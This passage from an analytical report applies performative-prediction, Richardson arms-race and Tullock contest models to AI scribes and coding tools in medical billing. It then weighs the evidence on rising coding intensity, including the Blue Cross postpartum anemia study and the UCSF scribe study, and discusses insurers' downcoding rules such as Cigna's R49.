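These swings depend on writers who respond fully to the latest rule and a reader that uses only the latest data. At s = 9, a reader that moves halfway to the refitted weight each time goes from 1.00 to 0.40 in three refits. Pooling the data from the last two rounds also makes the swings die out at s = 9, but not always at much higher values. At s = 100, a reader that starts at 1.00 ends up trusting the record in one round out of every three and nearly ignoring it in the other two. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative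 Prediction* (2024) proves a related result for a broad class of models: using two past rounds guarantees that the loop settles even if the data are a third more sensitive to the rule. Writers who adapt slowly also reduce the swings. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models writers who respond to a weighted mix of past rules. In the linear model with s = 9, the swings die out if writers respond to the average of the last two weights. A real insurer probably trains on more than one round of claims, so permanent swings as large as those in the table seem unlikely.

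### A general condition for settling

A prediction is "performative" if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study retraining in this setting, which includes strategic classification as a special case. They call a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces. The equilibrium weight in the linear model is an example.

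Their condition for reaching such a rule has three ingredients:

- ε is how far the data move when the rule changes by a given amount.
- β is how strongly a change in the data can change the slope of the reader's loss.
- γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around the best rule.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if ε < γ/β. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, which plays the same role as 2(1 − b) in the linear model. They also prove that for any larger ε, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

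Sometimes no stable rule exists. Suppose an insurer audits a diagnosis code heavily whenever it predicts that at least half of the claims with that code are false. Heavy audits stop all the false claims, and without heavy audits every claim is false. If the insurer predicts that all the claims are false, it audits heavily, sees no false claims, and changes its prediction to none. It then stops the heavy audits, sees only false claims, and changes its prediction back to all. This is a medical version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, in which retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The insurer would predict better if it stopped retraining and always predicted that half the claims are false.

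Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using real data on 18,357 people but invented rules for how they respond. The applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when features were hard to alter and failed when they were easy to alter. In a version with two features, the lender's rule swung back and forth. Altering features was equally hard for every applicant, so a loop can be unstable without the differences in gaming ability that matter in the linear model. The theoretical limits can also be stricter than necessary. A version of retraining that took one small step at a time settled in some runs, although none of the runs met the theoretical condition for settling.

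Data that writers can't influence make the loop more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if a share α of the data doesn't respond to the rule, the limit on ε rises by a factor of 1/(1 − α). If half of an insurer's data came from laboratory results that hospitals couldn't change, the rest could be twice as sensitive to the rule. But the stable rule then moves when the unresponsive data change, as they would if patients became sicker.

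A stable rule isn't necessarily the best one. In the linear model with s = 9, retraining with small steps leads to a weight of 0.40. If the reader committed to a weight of one third, writers would exaggerate less, the reports would explain 50 percent of the true variation instead of 40, and the reader's error would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. Refitting doesn't find this improvement because it treats the reports as fixed. The commitment is also hard to keep, because once writers have adapted to a weight of one third, the best weight for their reports is one half, so the reader has a reason to raise the weight with each new batch of data.

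Medical records also have many readers. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several decision makers who try to predict the same outcome. They prove that the system can settle at the best result for everyone, but can become unstable or even chaotic if the decision makers update too aggressively. The linear loop with one reader can only settle or alternate between two weights. If several insurers retrain on the same hospitals' claims, their weights could be much harder to predict.

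### Which side adapts faster

So far, the writers have adapted fully before each refit. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) lets both sides learn gradually and proves that their relative speed determines which side leads. A reader that rarely changes its rule gives writers time to find their best response, so it should choose a rule with that response in mind. If the reader updates much faster than the writers, the writers have to anticipate the reader's response instead.

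A spammer's best strategy depends on how often the filter retrains. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers should write whatever gets past it. If it retrains every few hours and they rewrite their messages once a week, getting past the current version gains them little. They do better to send messages that will make the filter let more spam through after it retrains. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

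Both sides can gain when the writers lead. In one example that Zrnic and colleagues solve, writers can shift their data by up to a set distance. If that distance is 2 and the data's true effect on the outcome has size 1, gaming adds 0.40 to the reader's loss when the reader leads and 0.25 when the writers lead, while the writers' gain rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The writers exaggerate less when they lead because a fast reader would respond to more exaggeration by giving the data less weight.

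This example shouldn't reassure insurers much, because every writer in it shifts its data by the same amount and the reader's formula has no constant term to subtract the shift. An insurer that could subtract average inflation wouldn't have this problem. Zrnic and colleagues also analyze a case where only undeserving writers exaggerate, which is closer to false coding. They prove that neither side does worse when the writers lead, and simulations show that both sometimes do better.

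The model also treats the writers as a single group, but one hospital's claims barely affect an insurer's next rule. In the linear model, a reader that subtracts average inflation pays the same total however much the writers exaggerate. The writers would therefore save money if they all stopped exaggerating, but each one gains by continuing. A coding company with many hospital clients might be large enough to consider how insurers will react, unless it competes for those clients by promising higher revenue.

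Medicare is a reader that adapts slowly, since it revises its hospital payment rates once a year. A private insurer that retrained its software every week could adapt faster than the hospitals it pays. But the proof requires one side to adapt much faster than the other, so it doesn't cover hospitals and insurers that both use AI to adapt within days.

### Two models of an arms race

Arms-race models leave out rules and reports and describe only how much effort each rival makes. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson devised a pair of equations for the military spending of rival nations. Let H be a hospital's effort on documentation and I an insurer's effort on review:

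rate of change of H = kI − mH + p

rate of change of I = rH − nI + q

Here k and r measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. The restraint terms, m and n, measure how strongly each side's existing effort holds back further growth. The constants p and q represent reasons to make an effort even without a rival.

If the insurer permanently raises its effort by one unit, the hospital eventually raises its own by k/m. The insurer responds to that increase by adding another kr/(mn) units. These additions shrink if kr/(mn) is less than 1, so the race settles when

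mn > kr

The two sides' efforts settle only if the product of their restraint coefficients exceeds the product of their reaction coefficients. The hospital's effort then settles at (np + kq)/(mn − kr), and the insurer's settles at a level given by a formula of the same form.

Suppose both reactions are 0.5 and the other four numbers are all 1. Each side's effort then settles at 2. If AI makes effort cheaper and both restraint terms fall to 0.6, each side's effort rises to 10. If they fall to 0.5, the race no longer settles. A modest fall in cost can therefore have a large effect on a race that is already close to the point where it stops settling.

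Richardson's equations describe habits of reaction, and nothing in them stops a hospital from spending $1 million to defend a $3,600 claim. A Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, adds a prize. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined activity. If the hospital's activity is x, the insurer's is y, and each unit costs c, the hospital's expected profit is

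Vx/(x + y) − cx

The hospital adds activity until one more unit brings in as much as it costs, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = c. The insurer faces the same problem, so x and y are equal, and the condition becomes V/(4x) = c. Each side therefore buys V/(4c) units of activity and spends V/4, whatever the unit cost.

In a dispute over $3,600, each side spends $900. If a unit of activity costs $90, each side buys 10 units. If AI cuts the cost to $9, each side buys 100 units, still spends $900, and still has an even chance of winning.

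If instead only the hospital's cost falls, to $9 a unit, while the insurer still pays $90, the hospital wins 91 percent of the time. Each side spends only about $298, because the insurer has little reason to fight. The hospital's expected profit rises from $900 to about $2,975, while the insurer's falls to about $30. If the insurer then buys similar software, both sides go back to spending $900 and expecting $900 in profit. Each side therefore has a strong reason to adopt the technology, even though neither gains once both have it.

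The V/4 figure also depends on how strongly activity affects the outcome. If the chance of winning depends on activity raised to a power z (no greater than 2), each side spends zV/4. AI could therefore raise spending by making extra activity more likely to change the outcome, or reduce it if most disputes had answers that no amount of argument could change.

### The same effort can help or harm the record

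Both models describe effort but not how informative the record is. Predicting what happens to the record requires an assumption about what that effort produces.

Suppose a tenfold fall in cost leads to ten times as much activity, and the record initially explains 68 percent of the true variation between patients. If the activity is exaggeration, as in the linear model, every writer's gaming ability rises tenfold and s rises from 1 to 100. The record then explains only 20 percent of the variation in equilibrium. A reader that refits fully after each round wouldn't reach that equilibrium, because s is far above 4.

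If both sides instead gather evidence, such as independent test results of equal quality, ten times as many results would raise the share from 68 to 96 percent. This assumes that both sides add every result to the record, including unfavorable ones. If they add only more arguments about facts already in the record, the share stays at 68 percent and readers have more to read. The contest costs the same in each case, so no one can tell from total spending or the number of appeals whether the record is getting better or worse.

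### Attackers, defenders and many kinds of claim

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies a Tullock-style contest to cybersecurity. In the model, the attacker's AI strengthens attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about how quickly these effects diminish, there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest. If that equilibrium is the only one, gradual adjustment leads to it from any starting point. Adjustment in separate steps is safe only if the steps are small enough, as in the retraining loop.

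Bono also derives a ratio that compares the effect of one more unit of attack with the effect of one more unit of defense. Suppose a defender has to spread a fixed capacity for investigation over N places. At the start of the race, with the paper's symbols simplified, the ratio is

R = AN/(D(1 + c(N − 1)))

A is the strength of the attacker's AI, and D is the strength of the defender's. The number c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning in one place helps the defender elsewhere. A ratio above 1 favors the attacker. If the defender's AI is twice as strong as the attacker's and there are 10 places to defend, the ratio is 5 when warnings don't carry over (c = 0), 0.91 when c = 0.5, and 0.5 when they carry over completely (c = 1). The ratio also rises as the defender invests, because the attacker then has more defenses to undermine.

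By analogy, the attacker could be a hospital that exaggerates and the places different kinds of diagnosis. An insurer that learned to recognize exaggerated sepsis would have an advantage if the same signs also revealed exaggerated kidney failure. But the analogy leaves out honest claims. In Bono's model, a lower rate of successful attacks is always better for the defender, so an insurer that refused every claim would score perfectly, even though its decisions would contain no information about the patients. The formula is a theorem about an idealized contest, and Bono doesn't test it on data from either field.

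### Errors that many systems share

A reader can often average out mistakes by combining many records. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why this may fail when many AI systems make similar mistakes. They divide each system's action into a part that corrects an existing error and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between systems, the variance of their average across N systems is

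(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term disappears as N grows. The formula holds mathematically for any group with those variances and correlations, but the size of the correlation has to be measured.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010, no matter how many were included. Remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. The evidence for the link with capability is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because all the pairs come from the same seven models.

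They also simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, prices followed an asset's true value more closely, because the AI traders reasoned similarly from good information. That similarity instead made prices less accurate when every AI trader received the same misleading commentary, which claimed that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

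An appendix applies the framework to medical billing. Providers' AI pushes the overall level of billing up, insurers' AI pushes it down, and systems on the same side make related mistakes. As each side learns from the other's behavior, its mistakes can grow. The example is only an illustration and uses no billing data or simulation. It also tracks only the overall level of billing, which could be right even if individual records were wrong. If hospitals added 100 false codes and insurers removed 100 true ones, the total would stay the same, but the record would contain 200 errors.

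Shared errors complicate the earlier conclusion that uniform gaming does little harm. If every hospital used the same coding software and it recorded ordinary breathlessness as respiratory failure, comparing hospitals wouldn't expose the mistake. The reader would need outside evidence, such as blood oxygen measurements, to learn how much the records overstate respiratory failure.

### When pressure moves elsewhere

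A reader that closes off one kind of gaming may face another. In the hospital simulation by Wang and colleagues, stricter audits led care teams to shift from upcoding to favoring simpler patients. With balanced financial and quality incentives, more frequent audits nearly eliminated upcoding, cutting its rate from 0.636 to 0.001.

The same setting already had other distortions. At the standard level of auditing, the upcoding rate was only 0.080, but teams delayed 29 percent of complex patients and 1 percent of simple ones. The hospital's performance score, which combined health, waiting times, refusals and cost, had a correlation of −0.66 with patients' true health, so teams with better scores tended to produce worse health. When Wang and colleagues raised the bonuses tied to the score from zero to the highest level they tested, the correlation went from −0.45 to −0.84. Diagnosis codes can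 become more accurate while another part of the record becomes misleading.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model search for better hospital rules. The best set for a mixed goal eliminated upcoding, cut the share of patients turned away from 6.8 to 3.3 percent, and kept about three-quarters of the funds that a profit-seeking hospital earned. But the search could also edit the formulas that determined how doctors and coders behaved, and it eliminated upcoding by adding an enormous penalty for large exaggerations to the coding formula. An insurer couldn't make that edit, because it can change what it pays for and audits but can't rewrite a hospital's motives.

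The simulation reproduces the direction of nine known patterns, including heavier coding when diagnoses raise payment, but Wang and colleagues did not calibrate it to any real hospital. The care teams also respond to rules that stay fixed throughout each run, so the simulation doesn't include an insurer that notices their response and retrains.

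## What have AI writing and coding tools changed so far?

The models in the last two sections do not show how much AI has changed real medical records. Hospitals now use two kinds of tool that can add a diagnosis. An ambient scribe drafts the note from the conversation with the patient, and a coding tool searches the finished chart for conditions that nobody has billed.

### How a low blood count becomes a diagnosis

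Suppose a healthy woman gives birth and loses a fair amount of blood. By the next morning her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has fallen from 12.1 to 9.6 grams per deciliter. She feels well. Her doctor says her blood count is a little low, which is common after birth, and tells her to take iron and have another test the next day. A tired doctor typing the note that evening might write only that mother and baby are doing well, in which case nobody would enter a code for anemia.

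A scribe would probably include the exchange in its draft note, perhaps as "anemia from blood loss: start iron, repeat blood count". Once the doctor signs the note, a coder can assign D62, the code for acute posthemorrhagic anemia (a shortage of red blood cells after bleeding). Under Medicare's payment rules, D62 counts as a complication, though not a major one, so it can move the stay into a higher-paying group.

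A coding tool can arrive at the same code even if nobody mentioned the blood count. It finds the drop in hemoglobin in the laboratory results and proposes the diagnosis. Coders are not allowed to turn a laboratory value into a diagnosis themselves, so the hospital asks the doctor, who can then add anemia to the chart. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wrote in September 2026 that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for AI to find. The coding tool can also work from the scribe's longer note.

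Two honest coders could disagree about whether this woman should have the code. The rules allow a secondary diagnosis if the condition led to evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or more nursing, and iron plus a second blood test arguably qualifies. Cheryl Ericson, a documentation specialist at a consulting firm, is stricter, writing in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that she would not ask a doctor about anemia if the chart showed only routine blood counts. A tool that looks for every arguable diagnosis would propose the code in every case like this.

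An auditor can check this code against the hemoglobin result, but has no such test for most of what a scribe writes. The doctor may not catch a mistake either. Dashevsky, a physician, says in *How Ambient AI Scribes Are Changing Medical Coding Intensity* (2026) that most doctors sign the note but don't see the codes on the final claim. Dashevsky also thinks doctors have long under-coded. For example, a doctor may treat a patient's chronic cough, adjust for a low sodium level and review a new diuretic, but code only one of the three.

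### What controlled studies of scribes found

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Of the 1,565 physicians, 698 started using one of two commercial AI scribes. The researchers compared changes in these physicians' billing with changes over the same weeks for colleagues without a scribe.

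Medicare prices doctors' services in relative value units (RVUs). Physicians with a scribe billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week, and they saw 0.80 more patients per week. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra weekly RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per physician.

Part of that gain came from seeing more patients. UCSF describes the 0.80 extra visits as a 2.8 percent increase, which implies about 29 visits a week. An additional 0.04 RVUs per visit adds about 1.1 RVUs a week, or roughly 60 percent of the total gain. Given the margin of error on the per-visit figure, that share could be anywhere from about a third to all of the gain.

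Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the larger bills reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not. The researchers adjusted for an index of each patient's recorded illnesses over the previous year. If scribes had already added diagnoses to those records, the adjustment would hide part of the scribes' effect. Insurers did not refuse a larger share of the claims, but an insurer can accept a claim without knowing whether it describes the patient correctly.

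HIT Consultant (2026) reports a similarly small effect in another study, in which clinicians with scribes handled 1.7 percent more visits. The associated revenue was $167.37 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year. This revenue paid for additional care, so it is not evidence of heavier coding.

Scribes may have a larger effect on the number of diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at Texas Oncology, a cancer practice, in which the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. They point out that doctors in Medicare Advantage gain from extra diagnoses only if their contract with the insurer gives them a share of the higher payment it receives.

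### Larger numbers from vendors and health systems

Vendors report much bigger effects. At Riverside Health in Virginia, relative value units for physicians' work rose 11 percent and diagnoses that count toward risk scores rose 14 percent, according to figures that Dai and colleagues trace to Abridge, which sells Riverside its scribe. Northwestern Medicine and Microsoft, which sells the scribe used there, report that the health system's clinicians billed more high-level visits.

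The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a hospital system where a scribe led to 5 percent more visits at level 5, the highest, and 7 percent more at level 4 among established patients. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, four times the UCSF estimate. The institute took these figures from a document on the returns from Suki, another commercial scribe. Another vendor, Ambience, advertises about $13,000 a year per clinician. Private insurers often pay more than the Medicare rates used in the UCSF calculation, which may explain part of the gap. Vendors also choose which customers to feature.

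Most of the available revenue figures for coding tools are advertising. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The vendor SmarterDx says its software found $5.3 million a year in new revenue for the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences and $11.3 million for McLaren Health Care. Arintra, which sells automated coding, reports a 5.1 percent increase in revenue at Mercyhealth. Wennberg and colleagues work on behalf of insurers, who cite these claims as evidence of a problem, so both vendors and insurers have reasons to prefer a large estimate.

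The Peterson institute also held a private workshop in January 2026 for leaders of health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Insurers there described an immediate rise in coding intensity when providers turned on AI tools. Caroline Pearson, the institute's director, says investors, insurers and providers privately agreed that scribes increase coding intensity: "One hundred percent" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). The providers' agreement is some evidence, since the admission doesn't help them in negotiations with insurers. But the institute's written report relies on the Suki document for its visit levels and cites the Blue Cross research for hospital stays, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

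*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the research and data company Trilliant Health, uses claims from many insurers to follow six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. It measures the share of visits billed at the two highest levels in 2018 and 2024.

| Health system | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
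|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

The increases are large but are weak evidence about the effect of scribes. Trilliant Health's analysis had no comparison group, and most scribe adoption came near the end of the period. In 2021, new rules removed the lowest level for new patients and based the level on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent. Visit levels were also rising elsewhere. Between 2018 and 2023, level 4 visits by established patients grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits to physicians' offices, according to an earlier Trilliant Health analysis.

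Trilliant Health considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would require some conspiracy among toolmakers or doctors at unrelated health systems. This is a stronger argument against deliberate fraud than against error, because health systems that buy similar software could all begin to overstate complexity without anyone planning it.

### Postpartum anemia in the Blue Cross study

The March 2026 study by Wennberg and colleagues covers hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 in Blue Cross plans with about 62 million members. It is limited to payment groups with severity levels, and it counts a stay as complex if the hospital billed it with a complication. The researchers ranked hospitals by how much their share of complex stays had grown. That share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the top tenth of hospitals and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the rest.

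To see whether care had changed too, the researchers compared how often hospitals coded D62 in maternity stays with how often they gave blood transfusions, a common treatment for serious blood loss. They used a different group of fast-growing hospitals here, those where the share of maternity stays coded D62 had grown by more than 30 percent. The last two rows of the table follow from the published rates.

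| | Fast-growing hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity stays with the anemia code, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Maternity stays with the anemia code, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Maternity stays with a transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Maternity stays with a transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 anemia codes, spring 2022 | 20 | 14 |
| Transfusions per 100 anemia codes, early 2025 | 10 | 13 |

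The transfusion rate in the fast-growing hospitals rose by half, though from a very low level, and Wennberg and colleagues call it relatively flat. If the newly coded patients had needed blood as often as those coded in 2022, the rate would have reached about 2.5 percent. The typical new case was therefore milder than the old ones, or wasn't a real case.

Because the researchers chose these hospitals for their growth, some of the increase comes from the selection itself. A hospital with 250 maternity stays, the minimum for inclusion, would have only about 10 anemia codes at the 2022 rate, so a few more by chance could put it in the fast-growing group. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the anemia code also rose across all hospitals, which were not selected for growth. It went from 6.8 to 9.3 percent of maternity stays, while transfusions rose only from 1.0 to 1.1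 percent.

The fast-growing hospitals also started out coding anemia much less often than the others, which suggests that they had been leaving out real cases. In 2022 they had more transfusions per anemia code, as one would expect if they coded only the more serious cases. By 2025 the other hospitals had about 13 transfusions per 100 anemia codes. At that ratio, the fast-growing hospitals would have coded anemia in about 9 percent of maternity stays. This rough estimate assumes that both groups give transfusions equally readily. If they do, a little over half of the fast-growing hospitals' increase could be catching up, and the rest went beyond the other hospitals' practice.

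### Was it AI?

Wennberg and colleagues did not observe which hospitals used AI. They cite surveys showing widespread adoption and press releases from vendors and health systems announcing new tools, but they don't match these to the hospitals whose coding grew. The news site Digital Health Insights reasonably describes the link between AI and higher costs as suggestive, not definitive.

The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. The study treats 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption. Yet in the tenth of hospitals with the most growth, more than half of the total rise in the complex share had already happened by the last quarter of 2023, when the share reached 54.2 percent. Some hospitals may have adopted AI early. But hospitals also increased their coding substantially in the 2010s with human coders and older software, so such growth doesn't by itself indicate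 that AI was the cause.

The study's stated aim is to describe trends, without judging whether particular diagnoses were appropriate or what hospitals intended. But the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's publicity for it, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, describes the pattern as upcoding. The association represents insurers that would save money if hospitals coded less. The data come from its members' claims, so independent researchers would need access to those claims to check the results.

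### Four cost estimates

Blue Cross has published several cost estimates, which reporters can easily confuse because two of them are nearly the same size.

| Published | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anemia codes in maternity stays in the plans studied | $22 million |
| March 2026 | Hospital inpatient spending nationwide | $663 million |
| March 2026 | Outpatient spending nationwide | At least $1.67 billion |
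| September 2026 | Inpatient spending by Blue Cross companies in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 | $942 million, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses |

The two nationwide figures appear in a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, but not in the study. The study reports that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024 and attributes about a fifth of that rise to coding. The study spreads the $22 million over its whole timeline, whereas the association's summary says the cost arose in one year.

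The $942 million estimate uses a different period and baseline from the March figures, so it neither updates them nor adds to them. The share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37 percent at the start of 2023 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, according to *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026). The March percentages are higher, presumably because that study left out payment groups without severity levels.

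The main example is patients having major bowel surgery. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that their diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55 percent and their diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33 percent. A blood test can reveal excess acid, so a chart-scanning tool could easily propose that diagnosis. The association also found that transfusions had not increased among the patients with anemia. It concluded that AI was finding more billable conditions in patients who were no sicker.

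That conclusion goes beyond the evidence in the same way as in March. AI, human coders or sicker patients can all cause a costly rise in complex stays, and the $942 million figure doesn't separate them. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged there "may be an element of correct coding there" but thought technology-enabled upcoding was more likely.

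### The hospitals' replies

The hospitals' most direct reply is that a patient can have anemia without receiving a transfusion. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, which represents finance staff at hospitals and other health organizations, says that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation. Ericson adds that doctors first treat heavy bleeding after birth with fluids and drugs that make the uterus contract. Allowing the code only after a transfusion would contradict the official guidelines.

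This is a good defense of an individual code, but it doesn't explain why anemia codes tripled in some hospitals and barely changed in others. Ericson suggests that safety measures from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, may have made staff more alert to bleeding, but those measures would presumably have affected both groups. Ericson also concedes that some hospitals may over-report anemia and that consultants have pushed the limits of what qualifies.

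The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that hospital patients are getting sicker because the population is aging and chronic disease is spreading. Simpler care is also moving to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder cases in the hospital. The fact sheet adds that changes in coding guidelines and fuller documentation with AI also raise recorded complexity, and that humans still check the codes.

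The move to outpatient care could explain part of the increase in complex stays. If a hospital starts sending patients home on the day of a simple operation, the complex share of its remaining inpatients rises, even if coding doesn't change. But most births still involve an inpatient stay, and an aging population has little effect on maternity wards, so neither trend would explain much of an increase in complex births. The American Hospital Association also cites a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as a sign of sicker patients. Hospitals' own codes help determine that index, so heavier coding would raise it too.

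Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota quoted by HFMA, thinks the explanation for the increase in coding is "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and more money for the same care. That seems right for anemia, where the numbers could reflect both a correction of past undercoding and some overcoding.

### Payment and information

Most of these results concern payment or the number of entries, so they don't show whether the new entries were accurate. Physicians' RVUs, vendors' revenue claims and the $942 million could be the same either way. The extra diagnosis per visit at Texas Oncology could have filled a gap in the record or added an error.

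The mix of visit levels limits how much a reader can learn from them. At Trilliant Health's system C, 80 percent of new patients' visits were at the two highest levels in 2024. A reader could therefore learn at most 0.72 bits from knowing whether a visit was in that group, down from 0.97 in 2018, even if every level were correct. The limit hardly changed at system B, where visits were still split fairly evenly. These limits leave out the finer distinctions between individual levels, and a reader can learn far less than the limit if the levels are wrong.

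The transfusion figures are more informative. In the fast-growing hospitals, an anemia code became a weaker sign that the patient had lost enough blood to need a transfusion. Kidney failure codes in Boston changed in a similar way, spreading to milder cases.

Only one of the findings compares codes with reviewers' judgments about whether patients had the condition. Wennberg and colleagues report that a Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers in complex coding. The share of maternity stays there with the anemia code had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria.

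That is a very low predictive value, even allowing for the plan's interest in the result. The study doesn't report how many charts the plan reviewed or exactly which criteria it applied, and a stricter definition of anemia would make more codes look false. It also doesn't establish that AI proposed the codes. The system coded almost a quarter of its new mothers as anemic, while the figure at a typical hospital was closer to 8 percent, so the result is weak evidence about typical hospitals.

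Even at this hospital system, the audit can't show whether the record became less informative overall. If 50 of every 1,000 new mothers truly had anemia and a fifth of the 2024 codes were correct, slightly more than the audit found, the answer would still depend on how accurate the codes were in 2022, which the plan did not report.

| Per 1,000 maternity stays | 2022, if every code was right | 2022, if about three-quarters were right | 2024, if a fifth were right |
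|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases coded | 29 | 22 | 47 |
| False cases coded | 0 | 7 | 188 |
| Real cases missed | 21 | 28 | 3 |
| Information per stay | 0.14 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.09 bits |

If every code was right in 2022, the record had lost more than a third of its information by 2024. If about a quarter of the 2022 codes were wrong, the record became slightly more informative, because the hospital found nearly all the cases it used to miss. If there were 80 real cases per 1,000 instead of 50, the 2024 record would be less informative than the 2022 record under either assumption.

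To settle this, researchers would have to check stays with and without the code, from before and after a hospital adopted a tool on a known date. UCSF had the adoption dates for its physicians' scribes. A hospital that knew when it adopted its coding software could compare its anemia codes with the hemoglobin results in its charts.

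## How do insurers' systems respond, and what do they add to the record?

An insurer that suspects overbilling can read the notes behind a claim more closely, use a rule to cut the payment without opening the notes, or demand more documentation before it pays. These responses have different effects on a doctor's incentive to be accurate.

Close reading pays doctors whose notes support their codes. Unless the insurer also checks the notes against outside evidence, this mainly encourages fuller notes.

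If an insurer's payment rule ignores the notes, the insurer pays the same for a well-supported claim as for an unsupported one. A doctor then gains nothing by describing the visit more accurately, except on appeal, but can gain by changing something the rule uses, such as the diagnosis listed first.

Requiring supporting notes raises the cost of every claim, honest or not. It deters doctors who have no notes to send, but less so once software can write them at almost no cost. In 2023, Cigna, a large insurer, planned to require notes with certain claims for a visit and a minor procedure on the same day (Cantrell, 2023, *Cigna to require more documentation for claims that bill an E/M visit*), but then delayed the plan.

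Maryland law allows some of these responses and prohibits others. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026), an insurer that reasonably suspects improper coding may dispute a claim and ask for records. If an audit finds a pattern of improper coding, the insurer may require that provider to attach records to its claims. But it may not lower a code on its own assessment and leave the provider to object.

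### Cigna's rule for high-level visits

Cigna introduced such a rule, called R49, on October 1, 2025. It covers six codes for office visits and consultations at levels 4 and 5, the two highest. Cigna pays for the level below if the "encounter criteria on the claim" don't support the level billed, according to policy wording quoted in a protest letter from the American Medical Association (AMA (2025)). Cigna gives earache and sore throat as examples of diagnoses that may not justify a high level (Cantrell (2025), *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*).

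Cigna applies the rule only to doctors whose claims over 12 months show that they consistently bill higher levels than their peers for diagnoses that are not usually complex. *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (Pierce, 2025) reports that Cigna first planned to include all doctors. Cigna expected the narrower rule to leave unaffected almost 99 percent of the clinicians in its network, and more than 97 percent of those who bill levels 4 and 5.

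Cigna told Texas doctors that it would review each claim individually. But the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) says Cigna confirmed that it changed codes based only on its internal assessment, and that doctors who disagreed had to appeal with more information. A diagnosis alone is poor evidence of a visit's level, because a doctor who sees a patient for a sore throat may also treat the patient's diabetes and depression during that visit.

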